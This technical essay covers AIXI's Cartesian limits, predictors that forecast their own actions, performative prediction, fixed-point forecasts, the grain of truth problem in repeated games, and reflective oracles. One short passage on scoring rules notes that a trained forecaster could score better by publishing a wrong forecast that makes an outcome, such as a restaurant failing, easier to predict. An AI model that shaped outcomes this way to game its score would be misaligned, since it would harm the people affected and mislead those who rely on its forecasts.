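In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger argues that Solomonoff induction has a more serious fault than being uncomputable. He calls it "Cartesian", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate kinds of thing. A computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that its surroundings could damage or alter, and its heat and light would affect those surroundings. But its hypotheses describe only how observations follow from earlier observations and actions, so none of them identifies the approximation's computation with a particular physical machine.

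Bensinger's best-known example is an AIXI that drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. All its hypotheses predict further observations after the anvil lands. Bensinger thinks adding programs that halt wouldn't help much, because the instruction to halt makes a program longer and nothing in AIXI's experience would favour the longer program.

An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that death need not be a special case. It can be described as a stream of blank observations with the lowest possible reward, and AIXI has hypotheses that predict such a stream. AIXI might not know that anvils are dangerous before trying one, but the same is true of any learner, whether or not it understands its own workings. AIXI's hypotheses can also describe damage to its hardware. If a blow makes the command "raise the left arm" raise the right one, this is a computable environment in which commands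 have different effects after a certain time. If the change were uncomputable, no computable agent could understand it either.

The reply works well for M as a forecaster. M doesn't act, so it can't drop an anvil on itself, and it can learn from its data that a certain kind of event comes before blank readings. The reply works less well for the board. The specialist assumes that the environment is computable given AIXI's actions. The mayor's behaviour is computable given M's forecast, but M has to make that forecast first.

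### Forecasting one's own actions

One way to remove the boundary is to treat the predictor's own outputs as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this idea in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, using an agent they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only its observations, whereas joint AIXI applies M to a single record of alternating actions and observations.

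This changes what the agent infers from its own actions. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and always gets a reward. Under the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and never gets one. Pressing doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. But pressing is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its weight to 0.9, so the agent expects a reward with probability 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't. Ordinary AIXI, which doesn't update on its own actions, would expect a reward with probability 0.5 either way.

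Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that no hypothesis in M can carry out, so the full record of actions and observations comes from outside M's class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent can still predict its observations. In their simplest environment, each observation copies the action just before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of copies falls to zero, so its log loss on them grows without limit, while ordinary AIXI's loss stays bounded. Joint AIXI's failure follows from the result about unnormalised M and repeated bits.

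Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalising fixes this if the environment is deterministic and computable. Normalised joint AIXI's probability for the correct observation then tends to 1, whatever the actions are. They doubt that the result extends to environments with some randomness. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences of actions itself. If it never did, it might learn well even without normalising.

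If we treat the board as the action and the mayor's decision as the observation, the positive result applies to the mayor. Normalised M, given a record of what its board has shown, would eventually predict that the mayor will do the opposite. It would then make two conflicting forecasts each day. The first, which it posts, might slightly favour yes. Once "yes" is on the board and in the record, the second would give no a probability close to 1. M can't post the second forecast instead, because the mayor would respond to a "no" on the board by choosing yes.

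In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also have agents predict their own actions, and they regard the evidence an agent gets from its own actions as an advantage. An agent playing against a copy of itself can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Their convergence guarantee requires the hypotheses to include the true universe, with the agent in it, and the hypotheses in ordinary M do not include it.

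### When people read the forecast

Even a predictor that considered every possible hypothesis would have to find a forecast that stays correct after people have read it. Whether such a forecast exists depends on how they react to it.

On the bridge, the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.6p when the board shows a forecast of p. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625, or 56.25 per cent.

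Suppose a strike succeeds exactly when two unions both join, and each joins independently with probability p, the published chance of success. The actual chance of success is then p², which equals p only when p is 0 or 1. Forecasts of certain failure and certain success would therefore both be correct, while any forecast in between would be too high.

The mayor says yes if the board shows a probability of yes below 0.5, and no otherwise. No forecast on the board can be correct, because a forecast below 0.5 makes yes certain and any other forecast makes it impossible.

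| Reaction to a published forecast p | Chance if the board shows 0.9 | Fixed points | What normalised M's forecasts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.36 | 0.5625 | Approach 0.5625 |
| Strike: p² | 0.81 | 0 and 1 | Can settle near 0 or near 1 |
| Mayor: yes if p is below 0.5, otherwise no | 0 | None | Approach 0.5 |

Some social scientists had thought that a public prediction about people could never be reliably correct, because people would react to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it. For a single probability, a graph of the resulting chance against the published forecast is enough to show this. The chance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line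 on which the two are equal. The forecast at that point is correct. The curve for the mayor's reaction misses the diagonal because it jumps from 1 to 0.

A critic of Simon's proof objected that it treats quantities as continuous when they are not. Votes do come in whole numbers, but forecasting probabilities often answers the objection, since the chance that a given number of people vote a certain way can vary smoothly. Even when a fixed point exists, it may be of little use, because a small error in the forecast can cause a much larger change in the probability being forecast. Suppose a less decisive mayor says yes with a probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The fixed point is 0.5, but if the board showed 0.501, the chance would be 0.45.

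Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of markets under uncertainty. If public predictions use more than a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

### Which fixed point would M reach?

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't cover the bridge, because the source is outside M's class, but dominance is enough to prove convergence here. Consider a predictor that always forecasts 0.5625 but never posts its forecasts. When M posts a forecast above 0.5625, drivers stay away and the true chance falls below 0.5625. A forecast below 0.5625 has the opposite effect. Either way, the constant forecast is closer to the true chance and has a lower expected loss. Because M dominates the constant predictor, M's regret relative to it is bounded on every sequence.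 The expected differences in loss therefore have a finite sum, and M's forecasts approach 0.5625 with probability 1.

If the rival has a weight of 2^−20, M's expected total regret is at most 20 bits. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.063 bits to this total, so we should expect fewer than 320 such forecasts. M's forecasts about the mayor approach 0.5. They also approach 0.5 on the sequence built against M, where 0.5 is not a correct forecast.

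The strikes can succeed for ever or fail for ever. Suppose the unions vote every year, and M gives the hypothesis "it always succeeds" a weight of 1/32. Normalised M then gives any unbroken run of successes, however long, a probability of at least 1/32. Each year's true chance of success is the square of M's forecast, so the strikes succeed for ever with a probability of at least (1/32)², or 1/1,024. If "it always fails" also has a weight of 1/32, they fail for ever with a probability of at least 1/32. A different universal machine would change these weights, and so could change whether the strikes succeed as well as what M forecasts.

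In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied simpler forecasters that keep retraining on data their last forecast has influenced, and named the subject "performative prediction". They showed that retraining settles down under certain conditions, including that the data don't respond too strongly to the forecast. In the bridge example, a forecaster who posts 0.9 sees jams on 36 per cent of days and posts 0.36 next. This raises the jam rate to 68.4 per cent, and posting 0.684 then lowers it to about 49 per cent. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the last, so the forecasts converge on 0.5625. With the less decisive mayor, each error would be 50 times the last until the forecasts swung between 0 and 1.

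### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Log loss is proper only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a new restaurant survives its first year with probability 0.2 + 0.5p when a newspaper forecasts p, because diners prefer places they expect to last. The forecast matches the probability it produces only at the fixed point, 0.4, where the newspaper's expected loss is 0.97 bits. If the newspaper publishes 0.18 instead, the chance of survival falls to 0.29 and the expected loss falls to 0.92 bits. The newspaper scores better with this wrong forecast because publishing it makes the restaurant's failure easier to predict.

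*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* generalizes this with a function f that gives the forecaster's belief about the outcome once it has published p. Its remedy, the stop-gradient, applies to forecasters trained by small adjustments. Each adjustment changes p to improve the score it would get if f(p) stayed fixed. When the forecast is 0.18, the chance is 0.29, so training raises the forecast, which also raises the chance, until both reach 0.4.

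Reaching a fixed point may not be enough if there are several. If training on the strike starts from a forecast of 0.9, the forecast drifts down towards 0, and the strikers lose a strike that a forecast of 1 would have won. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives an example where people copy the forecast, which creates many fixed points, and an arbitrarily small change in their behaviour leaves only one. A forecast can therefore be almost correct and still far from the fixed point. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance 0.85p + 0.045. A forecast of 0.8 then produces a chance of 0.725, so its error is only 0.075, but it is 0.5 away from the only fixed point, 0.3.

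M's forecasts follow from the weights and the data and aren't chosen to improve its score. M therefore has no motive to ruin a restaurant, though agents inside its hypotheses might have one. The danger is greater with a trained system, or with a person who uses M to compare possible announcements and publishes the one with the lowest expected loss.

### What would have happened under another forecast?

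Regret compares two predictors' losses on the same record, but when people react to forecasts, the record depends on which predictor's forecasts they read. Suppose customers rush to withdraw their money from a bank, causing it to fail, if the published probability of failure is above one half, and the bank survives otherwise. M publishes 99 per cent and the bank fails. M loses 0.014 bits, while a rival that assigned 1 per cent loses 6.6 bits. If the rival's forecast had been published instead, the bank would have survived and the rival would have lost only 0.014 bits.

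M's regret is very low in this case, even though a different forecast would have saved the bank. The regret bound can't reveal this, because it holds for any fixed sequence, however the sequence arose. Anyone who argues from M's low regret that its advice would be good must also show that the advice didn't cause the events it was scored on.

Someone has to publish other forecasts to find out what effects they would have. A town could post random numbers on the board for a year and record the jams, while a second predictor took the numbers as inputs and learned how drivers react to them. The town could then solve for the fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after it is posted. This experiment is reasonable for traffic, but for banks it would include announcing that sound banks are about to fail. Without the experiment, hypotheses that agree about the effects of every forecast published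 so far can disagree about the effects of all the others, just as they can disagree about questions on a new subject.

### Training only on forecasts that nobody read

The alternative is to stop the forecast from affecting the data. We can adapt Christiano's coin for this. In 1 per cent of cases, chosen at random, nobody reads the forecast, and the outcome goes into M's data. In the other 99 per cent, people read the forecast, and the outcome is left out. M therefore always forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

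The mayor can't defeat this arrangement, because the board is blank on the days that count and there is no prediction to oppose. If a program describes how the mayor decides when the board is blank, M's usual guarantees apply again. The bank is safer too, since M would learn how often banks fail without an announcement, and a forecast of a panic would no longer cause the panic that confirms it.

However, the published number now predicts what would happen if nobody saw it, which is not what most readers want to know. Suppose the bridge jams on 70 per cent of days when the board is blank. M would learn to forecast 0.7, and posting 0.7 would bring the chance down to 0.48. The forecast would mislead drivers, who want to know about today's traffic. This kind of forecast works well for someone who wants a person's own judgement, because they usually want to know what the person would say without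 hearing the forecast.

Data also arrive slowly, because 99 per cent of the outcomes go unused, so M would depend heavily on background data.

Hiding today's forecast doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. After ten years of reading the board, drivers may have moved house or changed jobs because of it, so their behaviour on a blank day still depends on M's past forecasts. The record of blank days could then be uncomputable. Treating every published forecast as an input solves this problem, provided that the drivers' behaviour is computable given those inputs. The inputs would have to include everything the town had learned from M that affects the traffic.

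Christiano's procedure for considered judgement can't use hidden forecasts in this way, because the person is supposed to read the predictor's replies while working, and the aim is a fixed point, J = R[J]. The version with a depth limit comes closer, because the philosopher's answers at depth 0 involve no forecasts, so a program may describe them. If the predictor has learned those answers well, its replies to a philosopher at depth 1 are close to what that program would give, and the same reasoning applies at greater depths. Early in training, M's replies would still be mistaken, and the philosopher would be reacting to those mistakes.

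## Predicting other predictors: the grain of truth problem and reflective oracles

In the game of matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that has a copy of the other's code and chooses by forecasting the other's move. If each forecasts by running the other's program, neither run ever finishes, because each program starts by running the other. No other method could give both players perfect forecasts either. If the matcher were going to choose heads, the mismatcher would foresee this and choose tails, but a matcher that foresaw tails would not choose heads.

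Game theory usually lets each player choose a probability of playing heads. If both toss fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, object that this approach treats players as special, when real players are as much a part of their surroundings as rocks or clouds. The approach also doesn't explain how two predictors would come to toss fair coins. A matcher that has seen heads in nine of ten rounds has good reason to play heads rather than toss a coin.

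### Two learners who never learn

A player that learns from past moves doesn't need to run the other's program. Suppose both players forecast with Laplace's rule, play the best reply to the forecast, and play heads when the forecast is exactly 1/2. The matcher then plays 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads and 15 tails, while the mismatcher plays 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads and 13 tails. The matcher switches only three times in the first 36 rounds, so assuming that it will repeat its last move would predict it well. But neither player ever learns this pattern, because Laplace's rule is equivalent to a mixture of coins with every possible bias, and no coin produces steadily lengthening runs.

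These players' beliefs lack a "grain of truth", because they give no weight to the other player's actual strategy. Two players who used M would have a similar problem. Each one's moves would depend on M's forecasts, which no program can compute, so M's guarantees would not cover those moves.

Adding the missing strategy to the class doesn't solve the problem, because another strategy can then be missing, as Meulemans and colleagues describe. If we add the matcher's strategy to the mismatcher's hypotheses, the mismatcher's forecasts change, and its best reply may change too. If we then add that reply to the matcher's hypotheses, the matcher's best reply may also change. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

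Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes the other will cooperate until a particular round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. Once someone has defected, the best reply is to keep defecting. Before that, a player only has to choose when to defect first. So whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best reply is one of them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to break this property.

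The class of all possible strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive weight.

### What a grain of truth would achieve

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who have a grain of truth and repeat the same game with one another forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, holds independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy, and plays a best reply to those beliefs. They proved that, for any ε > 0, there is with probability 1 a round after which play stays within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players need not know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

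The proof depends on dominance. A mixture that gives the true strategies positive weight comes to forecast them correctly, and a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extends this from the next move to the whole future. Each player then plays the best reply to an almost correct forecast, which is almost the best reply to the others' actual strategies.

The players approach an equilibrium of the repeated game as a whole, but that game may have many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one they will approach. The theorem also assumes the grain of truth without showing that any large class provides one.

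### Two reasons to think it impossible

John Nachbar published impossibility results in 1997 and 2005. They apply to repeated games like matching pennies, in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and a player who sticks to one known move does worse than an opponent could otherwise force. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together in such a game:

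- Players learn to predict one another.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also has a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a reply in the class that is within ε of the best.

The conflict is easy to see when the matcher plays deterministically. The mismatcher can then win every round by playing the matcher's strategy with heads and tails swapped. The class contains this swapped strategy, so the matcher should be able to learn to predict it. But a matcher that could predict it would match it every time, so the matcher's losing strategy cannot be close to its best reply.

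In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games in which each payoff includes a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomises only when two moves have exactly the same expected value. With these payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so neither player randomises. If the players could predict each other, one of them would exploit the other's fixed pattern. Foster and Young concluded that, with probability 1, the players neither learn to predict each other nor reach a Nash equilibrium.

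### An oracle that may randomise

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, offer a way round these results. Let T be a program that may toss coins and query an oracle O, let x be an input, and let p be a fraction between 0 and 1. The query (T, x, p) asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, when T's own queries also go to O. The oracle is reflective if, for every such query,

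P(T outputs 1 on x) > p implies that O returns 1,

P(T outputs 0 on x) > 1 − p implies that O returns 0.

In all other cases O may return 1 with any probability, and it makes a fresh random choice each time.

If T always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the oracle may randomise only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p. It is less constrained when T may run for ever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must return 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, but the definition doesn't constrain it in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version, which assigns a single number q to each program and input. The oracle returns 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and may randomise only when p equals q.

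In the example, q could be 0.4. The oracle then in effect divides the missing 0.2 equally, giving 1 a probability of 0.4 and 0 a probability of 0.6. A program can find q by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and ten queries narrow that interval to a width of 1/1,024.

### The program that does the opposite

A program can query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and then do the opposite. If the oracle returns 1, meaning that the program will probably output 1, the program outputs 0, and if the oracle returns 0, the program outputs 1.

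Let a be the probability that the oracle returns 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the definition requires a to be 1. If a is above 1/2, the definition requires a to be 0. Only a = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the definition allows the oracle to randomise.

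The consistent answer can be a biased coin flip. If the program uses the threshold 0.8, the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.2, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

Matching pennies works in the same way. Suppose each player asks the oracle once which move has the higher expected value. The matcher should play heads if the mismatcher plays heads with probability above 1/2, and the mismatcher should play heads if the matcher plays heads with probability below 1/2. If either player favoured one side, the oracle's two answers could not both be right, so both players must play heads with probability 1/2, which they do by following the oracle's random answers.

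Fallenstein and colleagues proved this for every game in which finitely many players each choose once between two moves. If the players choose by such queries, the oracle's answers to them are consistent if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle must answer infinitely many queries consistently, so solving a few examples doesn't establish that one exists. The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues starts from two infinite lists of probabilities. One gives the oracle's probability of returning 1 on each query, and the other gives each program's probability of outputting 1. From any such pair, they define which revised lists are acceptable:

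1. If the old list puts a program's probability of a 1 above p, the oracle's new answer is 1. If it puts it below p, the new answer is 0. If the two are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
2. A program's new probability comes from one step of its computation. If it tosses a coin, we average the old probabilities for the two possible continuations. If it queries the oracle, we average them according to the oracle's old answer. If it stops with a 0 or a 1, its probability is 0 or 1.

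A pair of lists that is an acceptable revision of itself gives a reflective oracle. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the oracle's answer jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, like the mayor's reaction to a forecast. But if the oracle may answer 1 with any probability at the threshold, this fills in the jump. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinite lists, covers rules that return a set of acceptable values, if the sets have no gaps and change without sudden breaks. It guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method of finding one.

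Leike and colleagues later showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their method numbers all the queries and searches through partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle assigns answers to the first k queries, in multiples of 2^−k. A program can test it by running the relevant programs for k steps and checking for contradictions. The search extends any partial oracle that passes and backtracks when no extension passes. Some partial oracle passes at every stage, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers always pass. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answer to any given query eventually settles.

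### Building the reflective predictor

The hypotheses in reflective Solomonoff induction are programs that take the bits so far and return the next bit, and they may query a fixed reflective oracle. Some of these programs run for ever on some inputs. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein and colleagues replace each one with a program that always finishes:

1. Query the oracle with p = 1/2.
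2. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
3. If it lands tails, change p to 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the oracle's answer, and repeat, halving the range each time.

The answers are the binary digits of q, and the coin selects the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The new program therefore outputs 1 with probability q. For q = 0.4, the digits are 0110 0110..., and 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/128 + ... = 0.4. The new program gives each bit at least as much probability as the old one did and stops after two tosses on average.

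To forecast the next bit after a string x, the predictor picks one of these programs at random according to the prior weights. It keeps the program with probability equal to the program's probability of producing x, and otherwise picks again. Once it keeps a program, it runs that program on x and outputs the result. This procedure carries out Bayes's rule. In the earlier toy mixture, after 0101, the predictor would keep the coin hypothesis one time in 16 and the alternating rule every time. Given their prior weights, the alternating rule would supply four-fifths of the forecasts, so the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 9/10, as before.

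Every step of this procedure is a coin toss, an ordinary calculation or a query to the oracle, so the predictor is itself a program with access to the oracle and belongs to its own class. Plain M lacks this property because programs without an oracle cannot compute its forecasts. The procedure needs prior weights that a program can compute and that sum to one. For weights that a program can only approach from below, Wyeth and colleagues construct a different program, which uses its own description to query the oracle for its earlier forecasts.

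The usual convergence theorem now covers every source that a program with the same oracle can compute, including sources that use the predictor's forecasts. Suppose a source queries the oracle to find which bit the predictor gives the lower probability, and outputs that bit. The predictor's forecasts approach 1/2, and so do the source's true probabilities, because the oracle must randomise when the two bits are equally likely. M's forecasts also approached 1/2 on the sequence built against it, but they were wrong because M determined every bit.

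This supplies what was missing from Christiano's procedure for considered judgement, where the predictor has to forecast a person who reads its replies. If a program with the oracle can describe how the person responds to those replies, the person is in the reflective predictor's class. The bridge is also in that class as long as the drivers' reaction to each posted forecast is computable, so the convergence theorem applies directly to the jams.

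### Rules that leave part of the answer open

Lattimore and colleagues asked whether normalised M learns a rule that gives only probabilities for selected bits, and the question is still open. Kusum proved that the reflective predictor does learn such a rule, whatever produces the other bits. A rule may also give only a range of probabilities. For example, it might put the probability that someone says yes between 70 and 90 per cent on questions about food, and leave all other questions unrestricted. If the rule is correct and has a 1,000-bit program, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted ranges is at most about 347, plus a constant. Solomonoff's theorem gives the same figure for a source with a complete 1,000-bit description.

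Kusum also proved a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. Suppose the predictor keeps making forecasts between 60 and 70 per cent, and we give less weight to those near the ends of the range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted share of these forecasts that come true eventually gets as close as we like to the range from 60 to 70 per cent. This holds even if an opponent chooses the bits. But calibration is a weak guarantee by itself, because a forecast of 1/2 for every bit is perfectly calibrated on the sequence 010101...

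### From forecasts to play

The table lists what converges in each of the main results about players who learn, and what the players must know.

| Result | Players | Game | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Lehrer | Best-reply players with a grain of truth | Known, repeated for ever | Play comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Leike and colleagues | Thompson samplers sharing a reflective oracle | Any computable game, possibly unknown | For each player, the probability of being within ε of the best reply goes to 1 |
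| Wyeth and colleagues | Best-reply players sharing a reflective oracle | Known, computable, repeated for ever | Play comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Players who also forecast their own actions, with a grain of truth | Many players, possibly unknown | Play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium |

Leike and colleagues constructed the first large class with a grain of truth. It contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. A player can choose between two moves by asking the oracle once whether the first has the higher expected value. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, and either move is a best reply.

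They also showed that a grain of truth isn't enough when the players don't know which game they are in. Suppose the matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. The mismatcher could win every round by learning the pattern, and the matcher could win every round by always playing heads. But suppose each starts with a strong belief that departing from its present strategy will bring no reward ever again. Each then keeps its strategy rather than risk its present winnings, so neither discovers its mistake. Both give the truth some positive weight, but they never collect the evidence that would increase that weight.

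Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making players explore. A player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. How long it acts on each hypothesis depends on how much it values future rewards. Because the player sometimes picks an unlikely hypothesis, it tries moves that a best-reply player would avoid. The players may begin without knowing that they have opponents, but they learn only about situations that arise, so they may still respond badly to moves that nobody makes.

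Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to their class, but did not construct the beliefs about opponents that the theorem requires. Wyeth and colleagues found this gap, constructed the beliefs, and showed that the players needn't know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, but such replies may lie outside the class, since the players rely on the oracle to break ties.

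### How the class avoids the impossibility results

The class fails Nachbar's condition that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart, as Wyeth and colleagues show with a diagonal strategy. This strategy uses a numbered list of all programs. On round t, it queries the oracle about program t and does the opposite of what the oracle returns. If program t is deterministic, its move on round t has probability zero under the diagonal strategy, so no deterministic program can always choose moves that the diagonal strategy might make.

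Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be arbitrary real numbers, almost all of which are uncomputable, but the class covers only computable payoffs. The oracle also affects the players' exact expected values, because it determines how to fill in the probability missing from programs that never finish, and this can produce the exact ties that randomising requires. The reply is sound, but it makes the equilibrium depend on a very delicate adjustment. If actual payoffs vary by amounts that no program describes, Foster and Young's result still applies.

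### Players who forecast themselves

Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own future behaviour. Ordinary AIXI plans all its later actions before choosing the next one. Self-AIXI forecasts its later actions as it would any other data, then chooses whichever next action looks best given those forecasts. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to human planning, since people also plan without knowing for certain what they will do.

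Catt and colleagues' results suggest that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches the best policy for its beliefs about the environment. They assumed that Self-AIXI's own strategy was among its hypotheses, but gave no class of hypotheses that includes it. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the class based on a reflective oracle does. The convergence proof is still incomplete because it also needs a technical condition on how the agent behaves when it departs from its usual course of action, and nobody has established that condition for any class.

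Meulemans and colleagues go further by giving an agent joint beliefs about itself and its surroundings, so its own actions can be evidence about others. Suppose two similar programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability 0.9 expects 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. It cooperates whenever this probability is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In a Nash equilibrium both would defect, because each player treats the other's choice as fixed.

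In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", every agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to everyone else's. Play approaches an "embedded equilibrium", in which those beliefs match the real similarities between the agents, only under further conditions. An agent that always cooperates never finds out what would have happened if it had defected, so two agents could keep cooperating because they wrongly believe they are similar.

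Meulemans and colleagues also argue that agents with a simplicity prior tend to expect such similarities. A description of a universe in which two agents run the same 1,000-bit program needs to include that program only once, whereas two unrelated programs of this length need about 2,000 bits. To give such agents a grain of truth, they define a framework called Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. Its predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

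### Which oracle, and whose?

Defining M's forecasts already required choosing a universal machine. The reflective version also requires choosing an oracle, because the definition of a reflective oracle allows more than one. For example, a program might query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and output whatever the oracle returns. If the oracle always returns 1, the program always outputs 1, which is consistent. Always returning 0 is also consistent, as is returning each answer half the time.

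The same freedom affects whole games. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. What ideal predictors would do on this road therefore depends on which oracle is chosen. Christiano's procedure has the same problem when a person answers each of two questions by copying their answer to the other, because a different oracle could change both answers from "yes" to "no".

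The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine can matter, but there is no such limit for the choice of oracle. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, because the outputs that an oracle assigns to programs that never finish can be chosen freely. An oracle could therefore contain a complete record of someone's future answers, and a predictor using it would lose only a fixed number of bits on that record. If the record were not computable with a second oracle, a predictor using that oracle would have a loss that grew without limit. Anyone who relies on the reflective predictor therefore has to rule out oracles that already contain the answers. Requiring the oracle to be limit-computable excludes some of these, but many remain.

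Everyone in the modelled world also has to use the same oracle. Suppose one driver's oracle has both drivers keeping left, and the other's has both keeping right. Each driver calculates correctly from its own oracle, but they crash. Experience would help if each driver's behaviour belonged to the other's hypothesis class, but nothing guarantees this. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept when an agent predicts itself, since the agent can use one oracle throughout.

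The assumption makes no difference for someone who never consults a predictor. If such a person's answers have computable probabilities, the reflective predictor can learn those answers, as M already could, because the class contains every computable measure whichever reflective oracle is used.

### What the repair leaves out

The reflective predictor can be right about the mayor only before its forecast is displayed. Suppose the oracle's random answers affect the rounding, so that a forecast near 1/2 is displayed as 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability. The mayor says yes after the lower number and no after the higher one, so a forecast of 1/2 is correct before the number appears. Once it appears, the shopkeeper who reads it can again predict the mayor perfectly. No oracle can produce a published number that stays correct when the reaction to published numbers has no fixed point.

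Reflective oracles let a predictor model others of equal power, but not more powerful ones. If the reflective oracle is limit-computable, worlds that contain a halting oracle also stay outside the class. Leike and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a program could use such a reflective oracle to decide which programs halt, it could calculate the oracle's answer to a query about itself, accurately enough to tell 0 from 1, and output the opposite. This calculation involves no chance, so the program's output is certain, and a reflective oracle would have to return that same output, which contradicts the program's design. Someone with a halting oracle could also compute the reflective predictor's forecasts, which are limit-computable, and build a sequence that goes against them, so that the predictor would lose at least one bit per step.

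The method for approximating a reflective oracle is also too slow to be practical. At stage 10, a partial oracle gives each of ten queries one of 1,025 possible answers, so there are about 10^30 partial oracles. Ten queries would not cover even one program at the precision needed for a decent forecast, and we can never tell from the search whether its answers have settled. Stopping it early gives us an ordinary computable predictor, as with M.

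Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about the approximation. They consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate it more closely the longer it runs, whereas ordinary AIXI may not be limit-computable. But they call its unlimited use of computation a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

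Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles. Real predictors that forecast each other will often be unsure what each other's programs output because they haven't had time to run them. They need probabilities for mathematical facts as well as events, and logical induction is designed to provide these.

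## Replacing the ideal with a predictor that can be run

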